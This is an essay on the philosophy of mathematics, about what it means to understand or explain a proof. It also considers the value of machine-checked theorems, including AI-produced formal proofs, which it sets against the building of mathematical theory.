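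A good reader can reconstruct the plan of the algebraic proof about sums of squares too. Expanding the brackets gives four squares, and the aim is to combine them into two. Turning a²c² + b²d² into (ac − bd)² requires subtracting 2abcd, and adding it back turns the other pair, a²d² + b²c², into (ad + bc)². The step no longer looks arbitrary, and on Hamami and Morris's account this reader fully understands the proof. But the reader may still wonder why the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares.

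Understanding a proof is therefore not the same as understanding why its theorem holds. Hamami and Morris recognise the difference, and say that the first is often a precondition for the second. But a reader can understand a proof by exhaustive search without understanding why the result is true. For example, anyone can grasp the plan of the computer search on Sudoku, which was to try every puzzle with 16 clues, without learning why the minimum is 17.

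### Proofs that explain

In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed that a proof which explains a theorem, rather than merely establishing it, relies on a *characterising property*, which sets an object in the theorem apart from others in the same family. The proof must make it evident that the result depends on this property. Someone who puts a different object into the proof should be able to see the theorem fail or change.

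*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes one of Steiner's examples, a proof that √2 is irrational. If √2 were equal to a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Squaring a number doubles how often each prime occurs in its factorisation, so 2 occurs an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b². The two therefore cannot be equal. The proof depends on how 2 factorises. The same argument works for √3 by counting 3s instead. For √4, the prime 2 occurs an even number of times on both sides of a² = 4b², so the argument fails, as it should, because √4 = 2.

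The norm proof fits this account well, since a reader can change the number system and see how the theorem changes. In 1987 Michael Resnik and David Kushner presented two proofs that fit it less well. One met Steiner's criterion but did not seem to them to explain anything. The other, a proof of the intermediate value theorem (a continuous function that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere), failed the criterion but seemed to explain as well as any proof could. D'Alessandro's *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* questions the broader assumption that explanations in mathematics always depend on explanatory proofs.

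Steiner's word "evident" causes a further difficulty, because what is evident to one reader may not be evident to another. A proof of 17 million lines might rely on a characterising property that no person could find in it. If explanation depends only on a proof's mathematical content, such a proof could explain its theorem even though nobody understands it. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, hold instead that a piece of mathematics explains only if it produces the right kind of understanding. On that view, a proof that has given nobody any understanding has not yet explained anything.

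### Do mathematicians agree about which proofs explain?

Mejía Ramos and colleagues tested whether mathematicians agree on how well proofs explain. They recruited 38 research mathematicians, 16 at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University, and used nine proofs of one simple fact: if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Each mathematician saw 20 random pairs of these proofs and chose the one in each pair that better explained why the fact holds. The researchers asked them not to consider how a particular audience would receive the proofs.

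The researchers used the 760 choices to estimate a score β for each proof. In their model, the probability that a mathematician prefers proof i to proof j is e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

| Proof | Score |
|---|---|
| Factorisation, in ordinary prose | 1.52 |
| Factorisation, in one line | 1.23 |
| Substitution of x = y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Proof by contradiction | 0.78 |
| Proof of the contrapositive | 0.56 |
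| Factorisation, in two columns with more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Picture of a cube changing shape | −1.97 |
| Computer approximation of the solutions | −2.70 |

When the researchers repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random groups and scored the proofs separately for each, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This may overstate how much individual mathematicians agreed, because group averages can match even when individuals often disagree. Proofs that hardly anyone would choose also raise the correlation. One example is the computer approximation, which shows only that the solutions are very close to 1 and 4.

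The prose and two-column proofs are the most revealing pair, because they factorise the equation in the same way. According to the model, a mathematician would prefer the prose version about 85% of the time, so the judgements must have depended partly on presentation, despite the instructions. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail in the two-column version hindered expert readers. If so, formal proofs should explain very badly, since they contain far more detail than either version. But this is only one pair of proofs, and they differ in layout as well as detail.

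Steiner could reply that readability distracted the mathematicians from what the proofs really explain. But philosophers usually defend accounts of explanation with examples they expect mathematicians to find explanatory. If mathematicians' judgements depend on the reader's convenience, they give only weak support to an account that leaves the reader out.

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, found much less agreement when they asked 112 mathematicians how accurately 20 adjectives, such as "ingenious", "intricate" and "useful", described a single proof. It was a proof that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, then some line contains exactly two of them. One group of 51 rated the proof high for beauty, precision and usefulness, while another group of 36 rated it low for all three. "Explanatory" was not among the adjectives, so this is only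 indirect evidence about whether they found the proof explanatory. But in an earlier study by Inglis and Aberdein, mathematicians tended to call a proof explanatory if they also found it useful, precise and not intricate.

Mejía Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to method, because people are better at comparing two things than at rating one. That is plausible, but their nine proofs were also unusually easy, and they expect less agreement about specialised proofs that readers approach with different backgrounds. Mathematicians may also agree more readily about conventional proofs. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments counted as proofs. The mathematicians agreed strongly about the typical ones but not about a visual argument or a computer-assisted one.

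### Understanding as a set of abilities

If what explains a theorem depends on the reader, we can ask what a reader who understands can do. In 2008 Avigad listed eleven abilities that people commonly have in mind when they say someone understands a proof. They include outlining the proof, picking out its key steps, explaining why a step is natural, saying where the proof needs each hypothesis, and generalising the result. Nobody needs all of them to understand a proof, and different proofs develop different abilities. Someone who has reconstructed the algebraic proof can justify and motivate its steps, while someone who has grasped the norm proof can also extend the idea to a² + 2b².

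Hamami and Morris regard Avigad's account as compatible with their own, since they describe how a reader comes to understand a proof and he describes the resulting state. They connect five of the eleven abilities with reconstructing a plan, and assign the rest to verification or to general mathematical skill. They count generalising as part of verification, which seems wrong for sums of squares. A reader can verify the norm proof without thinking of √−2, and thinking of it is one of the best signs that they have understood the proof.

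Avigad's account also covers concepts. Understanding the concept of a group, for instance, means being able to state the definition, recognise examples, tell different kinds of group apart and apply theorems about groups. This list of abilities has no natural end, which Avigad accepts because ordinary talk of understanding a concept is just as open-ended.

### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

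On one view, a person who understands a theorem simply knows more, because they know why it is true as well as that it is true. The philosopher Christoph Kelp defends a view of this kind. According to Hamami and Morris, he measures understanding of a phenomenon by how close someone comes to complete and well-connected knowledge of it.

Duncan Pritchard has argued that someone can know why something is so without understanding why. In Pritchard's example, a young child asks why the family's house burned down, and the child's father says that the wiring was faulty. The child now knows why the house burned down, but does not understand why without some idea of how faulty wiring starts a fire. Similarly, a number theorist might tell someone who has never met complex numbers that the theorem about sums of squares holds because norms multiply. That person could repeat the correct explanation but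 not use it.

Kelp's defenders can reply that this person just needs more knowledge, starting with what a norm is. More facts would help but might not be enough, because a student could learn every line of the norm proof, and every definition in it, and still not think of using it for a² + 2b². Avigad similarly describes knowledge as a static network of definitions, theorems and proofs, and understanding as what allows people to use it. Philosophers often distinguish knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. If knowing how counts as knowledge, then understanding may be a kind of knowledge too, but one that a person can't get just by reading a certificate.

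Jonathan Kvanvig separates understanding from knowledge in a different way, arguing that luck can rule out knowledge without ruling out understanding. Kvanvig imagines someone who learns from a book how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. The book is accurate, but the reader is lucky that it is. Kvanvig holds that the reader may not know the facts but can still understand the subject, because they grasp how those facts fit together.

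Such a case is harder to construct in mathematics. Suppose a student happens to pick the only sound textbook from a shelf of bad ones and works through its norm proof. The student was lucky to find the book, but they have checked each step, so they have their own grounds for the theorem and do not need to trust the author. Luck matters only if they take something from the book on trust, such as the rule that conj(αβ) = conj(α) conj(β). Kvanvig could then say that the student understands why the theorem holds without knowing that it does, but it is simpler to say that they know and understand how the theorem follows from the rule and have yet to learn why the rule is true.

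Pritchard takes a middle position. He argues that a person can understand something even if they were lucky to find a good source among bad ones, but not if they were lucky to be right despite a faulty reason. The people who relied on Voevodsky's false lemma had the second kind of luck. They were right about the main results, but part of their explanation was wrong, so they understood a great deal about the subject but not fully why those results were true.

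Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding something means grasping its structure, which is close to Hamami and Morris's idea of grasping a plan. She also holds that people can know something without being aware that they know it, but cannot understand something without being aware that they understand it. An experiment by Kinnear and Inglis, in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, gives some reason to doubt the claim about understanding. They had about 150 undergraduates read Georg Cantor's proof that no infinite list can contain every number between 0 and 1. The students reported how well they had understood the proof, answered 12 multiple-choice questions about it, and summarised it in 40 words or fewer. Ten PhD students then judged the summaries in pairs.

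The students' own reports of understanding correlated at 0.48 with their test scores and at 0.37 with the ratings of their summaries. A student's sense of having understood was a real but limited guide to what the student could do. The test included questions about applying the proof's ideas elsewhere, where a grasp of structure ought to help. This weakens a reply Zagzebski could make, that these tasks do not measure such a grasp.

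### Could a machine understand a proof?

Avigad deliberately does not specify how the abilities come about, so the account can apply to a student, a computer program, a neural network or a whole research community. A kernel checks steps but cannot outline a proof or adapt it, so it has almost none of the relevant abilities. An AI system that could do most of the things on Avigad's list would understand a proof in the same sense as a student who could do them. This matters in practice because, as Avigad noted in April 2026, AI systems were already producing new mathematical results with only modest help from users. The main argument for treating AI systems and students alike is that teachers already judge a student's understanding by what the student can do, since they cannot see into the student's mind.

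One objection is that a system might only reproduce answers from its training data. Textbooks discuss a² + 2b², so a system trained on them could answer correctly without working anything out. Students who memorise present the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to ask new questions. Avigad also would not accept correct answers from memory as understanding, because his account covers the reasoning that produces the answers as well as the answers.

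Another objection is that understanding is an experience. An essay on AI and mathematics in Boston Review quotes the mathematician Marie-France Vignéras, who says understanding "happens suddenly", when one direction becomes "more dense, or more luminous". If the experience is essential, no list of abilities is enough, and it is unclear whether AI systems have experiences at all. But Kinnear and Inglis's results suggest that even in people the feeling of understanding often doesn't match the ability, and the ability is what mathematicians need from someone who will repair or extend a proof.

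Teachers can use a few questions to judge whether a student understands a proof, because a student who can explain a proof well can usually adapt it too. These abilities may not go together in an AI system, which might write an excellent outline of a proof and then fail to notice that a small change makes the theorem false. This is a reason to test each ability separately, though it does not show that machines cannot understand proofs.

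Even if a machine understands a proof, the people who use the proof may not. The *Boston Review* essay quotes Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof "makes us wiser", and a machine's understanding does not meet that standard until people learn something from it.

### Tests of understanding

The tests below are based on Avigad's list and the tasks Kinnear and Inglis set, and they include sample answers for the norm proof. They work for both people and AI systems, provided the questions are new to them. Someone who merely accepts the theorem could pass few, if any.

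1. Summarise the proof in 40 words or fewer. *Sums of two squares are the norms of Gaussian integers, and the norm of a product is the product of the norms.*
2. Justify a step that the proof passes over quickly. *Conj(αβ) equals conj(α) conj(β) because multiplying a − bi by c − di gives (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i, which is the conjugate of (a + bi)(c + di).*
3. Explain why the author chose this approach. *With real numbers, a² + b² does not split into simpler factors, but with i it becomes (a + bi)(a − bi), and products are easy to rearrange.*
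4. Use the proof to calculate something. *To write 13 × 17 = 221 as a sum of two squares, multiply 3 + 2i by 4 + i. The result is 10 + 11i, so 221 = 10² + 11².*
5. Adapt the proof to a related theorem. *For numbers of the form a² + 3b², use √−3 in place of i.*
6. Say what goes wrong when the theorem changes. *It fails for three squares, since 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0², but 15 is not a sum of three squares. So no way of multiplying triples of whole numbers can make a² + b² + c² behave like the norm.*
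7. Recognise what the proof does not show. *If xy is a sum of two squares, x and y need not be. For example, 3 × 3 = 3² + 0², but 3 is not a sum of two squares.*

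## What is a checked theorem worth without a theory that explains it?

Someone who knows only that a theorem is true can still use it, because many uses depend on its statement alone. A mathematician who cites a lemma, for example, needs to know its exact statement but not its proof. An unexplained theorem is less useful to someone who needs a slightly different result, because they usually have to study the proof and change it.

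### A premise for other theorems

Number theorists have proved many results on the assumption that GRH is true. Now that GRH has a proof, which Rubinstein and others checked along with the Riemann hypothesis itself, those results hold without the assumption. Nobody has to revise the old arguments or know why GRH is true. In Lean, the change takes one step:

```
theorem unconditional (GRH Q : Prop) (h : GRH → Q) (grh : GRH) : Q := h grh
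```

Here Q is any result that follows from GRH. Lean treats h, a proof that GRH implies Q, as a function that turns a proof of GRH into a proof of Q. Applying h to grh, the proof of GRH, therefore proves Q, and the line would be the same if the proof of GRH were 17 lines long instead of 17 million.

The reference article *Generalized Riemann hypothesis* lists results that have been proved by assuming the hypothesis (GRH). For example, if GRH is true, the Shanks–Tonelli algorithm, which finds square roots modulo a prime, always runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. Other results in the article have long since been proved without GRH. Gauss had listed nine number systems, similar to the Gaussian integers, in which every number factorises into primes in only one way. Grönwall showed in 1913 that GRH implies Gauss's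 list is complete, and Heegner, Baker and Stark later proved it complete without GRH.

Primality testing shows in detail how an argument can use an unexplained premise. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for whether an odd number n is prime, which uses smaller numbers called bases. The test first writes n − 1 as 2ˢd, where d is odd. For each base a, it computes the remainder of aᵈ on division by n, then squares it up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If n is prime, aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. So either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither is true for any one of the bases, n must be composite.

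For example, suppose n = 2047, which is 23 × 89. Since 2046 = 2 × 1023, the test uses only the remainder of a¹⁰²³. Base 2 fails to show that n is composite, because 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves remainder 1, and therefore so does 2¹⁰²³ = (2¹¹)⁹³. Base 3 shows that n is composite, because 3¹⁰²³ leaves remainder 1565.

Passing for a few bases therefore doesn't prove that a number is prime. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that, if GRH holds, every odd composite n fails for some base no larger than 2(ln n)², so testing every base up to that limit is enough. When n is composite, the bases for which it passes belong to a subgroup, a set closed under multiplication modulo n, that omits at least half of the possible bases. GRH limits how long a run of small numbers can lie entirely inside such a subgroup.

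A number of 1,024 bits is at most about 2¹⁰²⁴, so its natural logarithm is at most 1,024 × 0.69315, or about 709.8. The limit is then

2 × (709.8)² ≈ 1,008,000.

If the number passes the test for every base up to about a million, it is prime. That conclusion depended on a conjecture until November 2026 and is now certain. A programmer can rely on it without having heard of a Dirichlet L-function.

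The practical gain is small, however. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a primality test that runs in polynomial time and needs no unproved assumption. Most software still uses the Miller–Rabin test, which runs the same check with random bases. Checking a million bases instead of 20 random ones takes 50,000 times as much work to remove a risk that few users worry about.

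A user also cannot extend the theorem to related cases without understanding its proof. According to the American Institute of Mathematics' *The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, GRH concerns the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians often use the same name for wider assumptions. Christopher Hooley used one in 1967, assuming that the Riemann hypothesis also holds for certain Dedekind zeta functions. He proved from this that, for infinitely many primes p, the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats in blocks of p − 1 digits, the maximum length. For example, 1/7 repeats in blocks of six digits. The proof of GRH does not cover most of these Dedekind zeta functions, so Hooley's theorem remains conditional. Alpöge expects the method to extend further, but someone who has only the certificate for GRH cannot tell whether it will.

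### A guide to effort

Once a question is settled, people can stop working on it. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, an essay Trefethen wrote before the proof, reports that computers had found more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function on Riemann's line and none off it. Further calculations may be useful for other reasons, but nobody needs to run them now to look for a counterexample.

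A refutation can save even more work, because trying to prove a false claim can take up whole careers. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power, for every n above 2. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find four fifth powers that do it:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Euler conjectured that at least five positive fifth powers are needed to sum to another fifth power, but 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator, since both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The calculation doesn't explain why these numbers work, but it gave mathematicians a conclusive reason to stop trying to prove the conjecture.

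The same equation was little help with fourth powers, where the question is whether three of them can add up to another. Noam Elkies showed in 1988 that they can, and the smallest number in his first example has seven digits. He found it with the theory of elliptic curves, which he also used to show that there are infinitely many examples. Lander and Parkin's search had already disproved Euler's conjecture as a general claim, but Elkies's method resolved the case of fourth powers.

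An unexplained answer can also misdirect mathematicians' effort. If they hear that a conjecture is false, they may abandon a nearby version that is true and would have served their purposes. To find that version, they need to know which hypothesis is too weak to rule out the counterexample. A short counterexample may make this obvious, but one inside a long machine-written proof may not.

### A guarantee for a product

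The absence of an explanation should matter least in software verification, because people who use software usually want it to work and have no interest in a proof of why it does. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code, since a proof checker will reject any invalid proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, in which a small test program passes many generated inputs to a library and checks for crashes. Fuzzing cannot test every possible input. There are 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer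 that tried a million a second would need about 38 billion years to test them all.

Claude instead proved that the test programs work for every input up to a given size, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each guarantee covers one of 239 test programs. For any input under 64 MB, that program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code as a check). The guarantee holds within a model in which the program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, has a fixed amount of memory, contains all the code it needs, and interacts with a Linux system that behaves as the model specifies.

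This guarantee is far stronger than a successful fuzz test but far weaker than a guarantee that the library has no bugs. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, unless the test asserted something about the picture. The proofs also don't cover faults caused by concurrent threads, code loaded at run time, or misbehaving hardware, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) points out.

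According to OpenNET, the proofs come to about 180 million lines, roughly ten times the length of the Riemann proof. Nobody has much reason to read them. But trying to prove the properties was informative, because it exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

A proof can guarantee more than the absence of crashes if someone writes a theorem that requires more of the code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of Lean proof depend on about 26,000 lines that users have to trust, which describe the required properties and the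 processor's behaviour.

Each of Anthropic's guarantees applies to one compiled program, but software changes constantly. Updating the code, or even compiling the same code with a different compiler, can change the processor instructions, and the old proof may no longer apply. An engineer who understood the proof could tell whether a change affects it, while anyone else would need a new proof. Getting a new proof may be an acceptable substitute for understanding the old one, since the whole project took only a few weeks. When a machine can prove each new version with little effort, engineers lose less than mathematicians do by not understanding the old proof, because engineers seldom need an idea that carries over to other problems.

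### A component that strangers can share

With Lean, people can also use one another's results without reading the proofs. De Moura compares a mathematician in a Lean project to a program manager who designs the whole while people around the world fill in the parts. The Simons Foundation describes how this worked for the prime number theorem, which gives the rate at which primes become rarer among larger numbers. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, had drawn up a *blueprint*, an outline of the intermediate statements and how they depend on one another. Volunteers, including software engineers with a few free hours at weekends, proved them one at a time. In June 2025, workshop participants worked through the remaining statements in a week, and Kontorovich added the last step.

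A contributor to such a project needs to know the statements of the lemmas they use, but can ignore the proofs. Later projects can use the same lemmas. The prime number theorem is an easy case, however, because mathematicians had understood it for over a century and Kontorovich had an outline of the whole argument.

For results that nobody could take in, the earlier examples come from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any choice of true or false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to study Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². They asked whether someone could colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. Let xₙ be true if n is red. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two conditions:

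(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅)

For each Pythagorean triple, one constraint rules out colouring all three numbers blue and another rules out colouring them all red. Heule and colleagues found a colouring that works up to 7,824 and proved that none works up to 7,825. They divided the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processor cores solved in about two days. The full proof is about 200 terabytes. A separate program checked it, so the parts of the calculation could be combined without anyone reading them.

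Another SAT proof shows that such a result may help little when the question changes. Suppose you take a sequence of +1s and −1s, choose a step d, and add up the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on. Paul Erdős conjectured that in any infinite sequence some of these sums get as far from zero as you like. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a SAT solver to show that the sums can stay between −2 and 2 for 1,160 terms but no longer. With a limit of 3 instead of 2, they found sequences of more than 130,000 terms, but the calculation for 2 gave them no way to show that such sequences must end. Terence Tao proved the conjecture for every limit in 2015, using a general argument that did not depend on the computer's result.

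Shared components in Lean have the same limit on a smaller scale. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project includes a checked torus estimate. If a mathematician's function has one derivative fewer than the estimate requires, they have to read the proof to see whether a better estimate is possible.

### How much does the bare answer matter?

These uses depend on people needing the answer. Lloyd Trefethen, an applied mathematician at Harvard, doubts that people need the answers to some of the most famous problems. His first example is the Riemann hypothesis.

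Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) the standard estimate of it. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate is at most a constant times √x ln x. If some zero has real part β greater than 1/2, then for arbitrarily large x the error exceeds

C x^β / ln x,

where C is a positive constant. This sounds like a dramatic difference, but Trefethen argues that the trillions of zeros already computed make it tiny in practice. Any exception would have to lie beyond them, and C would then be only about 10⁻¹³.

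Suppose that such a zero had real part 0.9. At x = 10²⁴, the formula gives an error of about 7 million. An explicit version of the bound that follows from the Riemann hypothesis, (√x ln x)/(8π), allows an error of about 2 trillion there, so counting primes of that size would not reveal that the hypothesis was false.

A pattern in the primes can hold over a huge range and still fail later, so Trefethen is right not to conclude that the computations had almost proved the hypothesis. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* explains that a close relative of the estimate Li(x) is above the true number of primes at every point up to 10¹⁹, yet mathematicians have proved that it falls below that number near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Someone who needs a claim about all numbers therefore needs a proof. Trefethen argues that the people who count primes do not need such a claim, and that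 the main benefit of a proof would be the methods it introduced. That makes it harder to say what was gained from a proof that arrived as 17 million lines of code.

The argument is much weaker for GRH. The trillions of computed zeros belong to the zeta function, while Bach's bound for a 1,024-bit number depends on L-functions associated with numbers of about that size, and there are far too many of these to check one by one. Trefethen himself quotes the number theorist Peter Sarnak, who knew of no "knockout consequences" of the Riemann hypothesis and found the problem interesting "when you add 'G' to 'RH'". Alpöge's project also covers GRH, so its bare statement is worth more than Trefethen's calculation suggests. Still, the example of primality testing shows that even a real consequence may come too late to change what people do.

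Trefethen makes a similar case about the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer is no, a standard example of a problem that should be hard is deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Yet SAT solvers handle many huge formulas well enough for industry to rely on them. An engineer could not use a proof that P and NP differ to determine which formulas a solver can handle.

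He also speculates that a problem may stay open for a century partly because it has so few measurable consequences to work from. If so, famous problems are a poor sample for judging the value of unexplained theorems. Anthropic and Theorem chose their 123 libraries because people use them, and the guarantee is worth having for those users even without a new theory.

The doubt is strongest for the Navier–Stokes equations. Engineers had never worried that smooth flows might break down, and research had suggested that any breakdown would need contrived starting conditions and might disappear if those conditions changed slightly. Trefethen wrote that if someone proved breakdowns possible, the next scientific challenge would be to understand why they have so little effect on real fluids. OpenAI has since supplied the proof, and Lean has checked it. The check confirms that a breakdown is possible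 but doesn't explain why breakdowns affect real fluids so little.

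## What does building a theory add to a stock of checked theorems?

Breakdowns in the Navier–Stokes equations have very little effect on real fluids, and explaining why would probably require a theory of how such breakdowns behave. Checking more theorems does not by itself produce that theory. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, considers theory building at least as significant as problem solving and thinks it needs a separate analysis.

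### What theory builders do

Theory builders choose definitions, which can be harder than proving the theorems that follow from them. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example from his own research. The proof of Theorem 0.5 in one of his preprints is a few pages long. The preliminaries were easier still, since they mostly repeat a dozen or so older papers with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Bessis never submitted the preprint to a journal, but a 700-page book uses its language, and he used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture in his field.

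A definition can keep a proof from becoming impossibly long, even though it never makes a new theorem provable. It is an abbreviation, so anyone can replace the new word with its meaning throughout the proof. Suppose someone starts from a basic notion and makes 30 definitions in a row, each of which mentions the previous notion twice. Written out in full, the last definition mentions the basic notion 2³⁰ times, which is over a billion. Avigad cites results in logic showing that auxiliary definitions and lemmas can similarly make whole proofs much shorter. He adds that traditional automated provers are bad at finding such definitions and lemmas.

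Theory builders also isolate lemmas that other people can reuse. Avigad compares this with modular software, in which a programmer can use one part without knowing how it works. Much of this work happens after someone has proved the main theorem. Richard Dedekind, for instance, published four versions of one proof about factorisation in number systems. Tao calls the last stage canonicalisation, in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage.

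A theory can also connect two fields and raise questions that nobody could have asked before, as Bernhard Riemann's work on the zeta function did.

### Riemann's zeta function and the prime number theorem

Number theorists often say that Riemann's complex zeta function made it possible for Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. Avigad asks what "possible" means here, since Riemann had mainly defined the function and derived some of its properties.

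The prime number theorem is the result that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/ln x, approaches 1 as x grows. The ratio is about 1.084 at a million and 1.039 at a trillion. Around 1850 Pafnuty Chebyshev showed that the ratio stays between about 0.92 and 1.11 for large x, but he could not show that it converges.

Leonhard Euler had already connected the zeta function with the primes in the eighteenth century. For real s > 1,

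ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = the product of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p.

As s approaches 1, the sum grows without limit, so there must be infinitely many primes. In 1859 Riemann let s be a complex number and extended the function to values of s where the sum has no finite value. He also found a formula that expresses the distribution of the primes in terms of the extended function's zeros. A later version of it, for x above 1 and not a prime power, is

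ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ − ln(2π) − ½ ln(1 − x⁻²).

Here ψ(x) is the sum of ln p over all prime powers pᵏ ≤ x, with k ≥ 1. For example, ψ(10) = 3 ln 2 + 2 ln 3 + ln 5 + ln 7, or about 7.83. The sum on the right runs over the nontrivial zeros ρ. The prime number theorem is equivalent to the claim that ψ(x)/x approaches 1 as x grows.

A zero ρ with real part β contributes a term of size x^β/|ρ|, which is negligible compared with x for large x if β is less than 1. If β were 1, the term would grow as fast as x and could keep the ratio from converging. Euler's product rules out zeros with real part above 1, so the question about counting primes reduces to whether ζ(1 + it) can be zero for some real t.

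It cannot. The short proof below is a simplification that Franz Mertens published in 1898.

1. For every angle θ, 3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ = 2(1 + cos θ)², which is never negative.
2. Taking logarithms turns Euler's product into a sum of cosines with positive weights. Combined with step 1, this gives ζ(σ)³ · |ζ(σ + it)|⁴ · |ζ(σ + 2it)| ≥ 1 for every real σ > 1.
3. Suppose that ζ(1 + it) = 0 for some t other than 0. As σ approaches 1, ζ(σ) grows like 1/(σ − 1), |ζ(σ + it)| shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of σ − 1, and |ζ(σ + 2it)| stays bounded.
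4. The product in step 2 is then at most a constant times (σ − 1)⁴/(σ − 1)³ = σ − 1. This approaches 0, so the product cannot stay above 1.

Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin also had to control the infinitely many terms together. Hadamard had developed some of the tools for this in 1893, in a general theory of complex functions that grew partly out of claims Riemann had left unproved.

Step 3 makes no sense for Euler's sum, which has no value at 1 + it. Mathematicians had known Euler's product for over a century, but with only real values of s, nobody could have asked the question whose answer settles the theorem. Allowing complex values let them ask it and use everything already known about complex functions. The method also carried over to Dirichlet L-functions, and in the same year de la Vallée Poussin used it to prove results including that about a quarter of all primes end in 7. The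 definition also led to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians worked on until November 2026.

Still, the theorem does not logically depend on any of this. In 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published proofs that use no complex analysis. So when number theorists say that Riemann made the 1896 proofs possible, they mean that his work made it possible for people to find them. Finding a proof without complex analysis took another half-century, even though mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true.

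### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians produce understanding, and that theorems are only part of how they do it. He remarks that people who print out the first 10,000 primes usually find that they did not want the list. He also objects to the popular picture in which mathematicians start from definitions and look for proofs of given statements, because it leaves out where the statements come from.

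*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that this essay is often quoted without its context. Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. He was therefore defending his record as well as stating a philosophy, and most of his evidence comes from two episodes in his career.

As a young man, Thurston worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one establishing which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field, though he thought many approachable questions remained. He blames his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and a system in which mathematicians need credit for proving theorems, because they saw little credit left to earn in foliations.

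Thurston took the opposite approach with three-dimensional spaces. He had conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces with standard geometries, and had proved an important case. He then spent years explaining the ideas rather than rushing out theorems, in notes that he sent to about 1,200 people. The field flourished, and others found new proofs of his result. Thurston doubted that a proof of the full conjecture would extend his proof of that case, and Grigori Perelman did prove it by a different method in 2002–03.

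Two fields, described by the person who shaped both, are weak evidence for a general rule, and foliations may have lost people for other reasons. But the episode shows that correct papers written by a person for other people can leave a subject with few people who understand it. Hundreds of papers written by a machine in one day probably carry at least as much risk of this. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), OpenAI's October release covered open problems "across all fields of mathematics".

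Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, praised Thurston's essay but thought it described the understanding a teacher wants to instil. They were more concerned about whether readers could rely on the published record. This was a serious objection in 1994, because mathematicians were already citing results whose full proofs few had seen. Formal proof now offers a way to meet it, since readers can rely on a theorem that Lean has checked if its formal statement is faithful. Thurston's question about what people have learned is still open.

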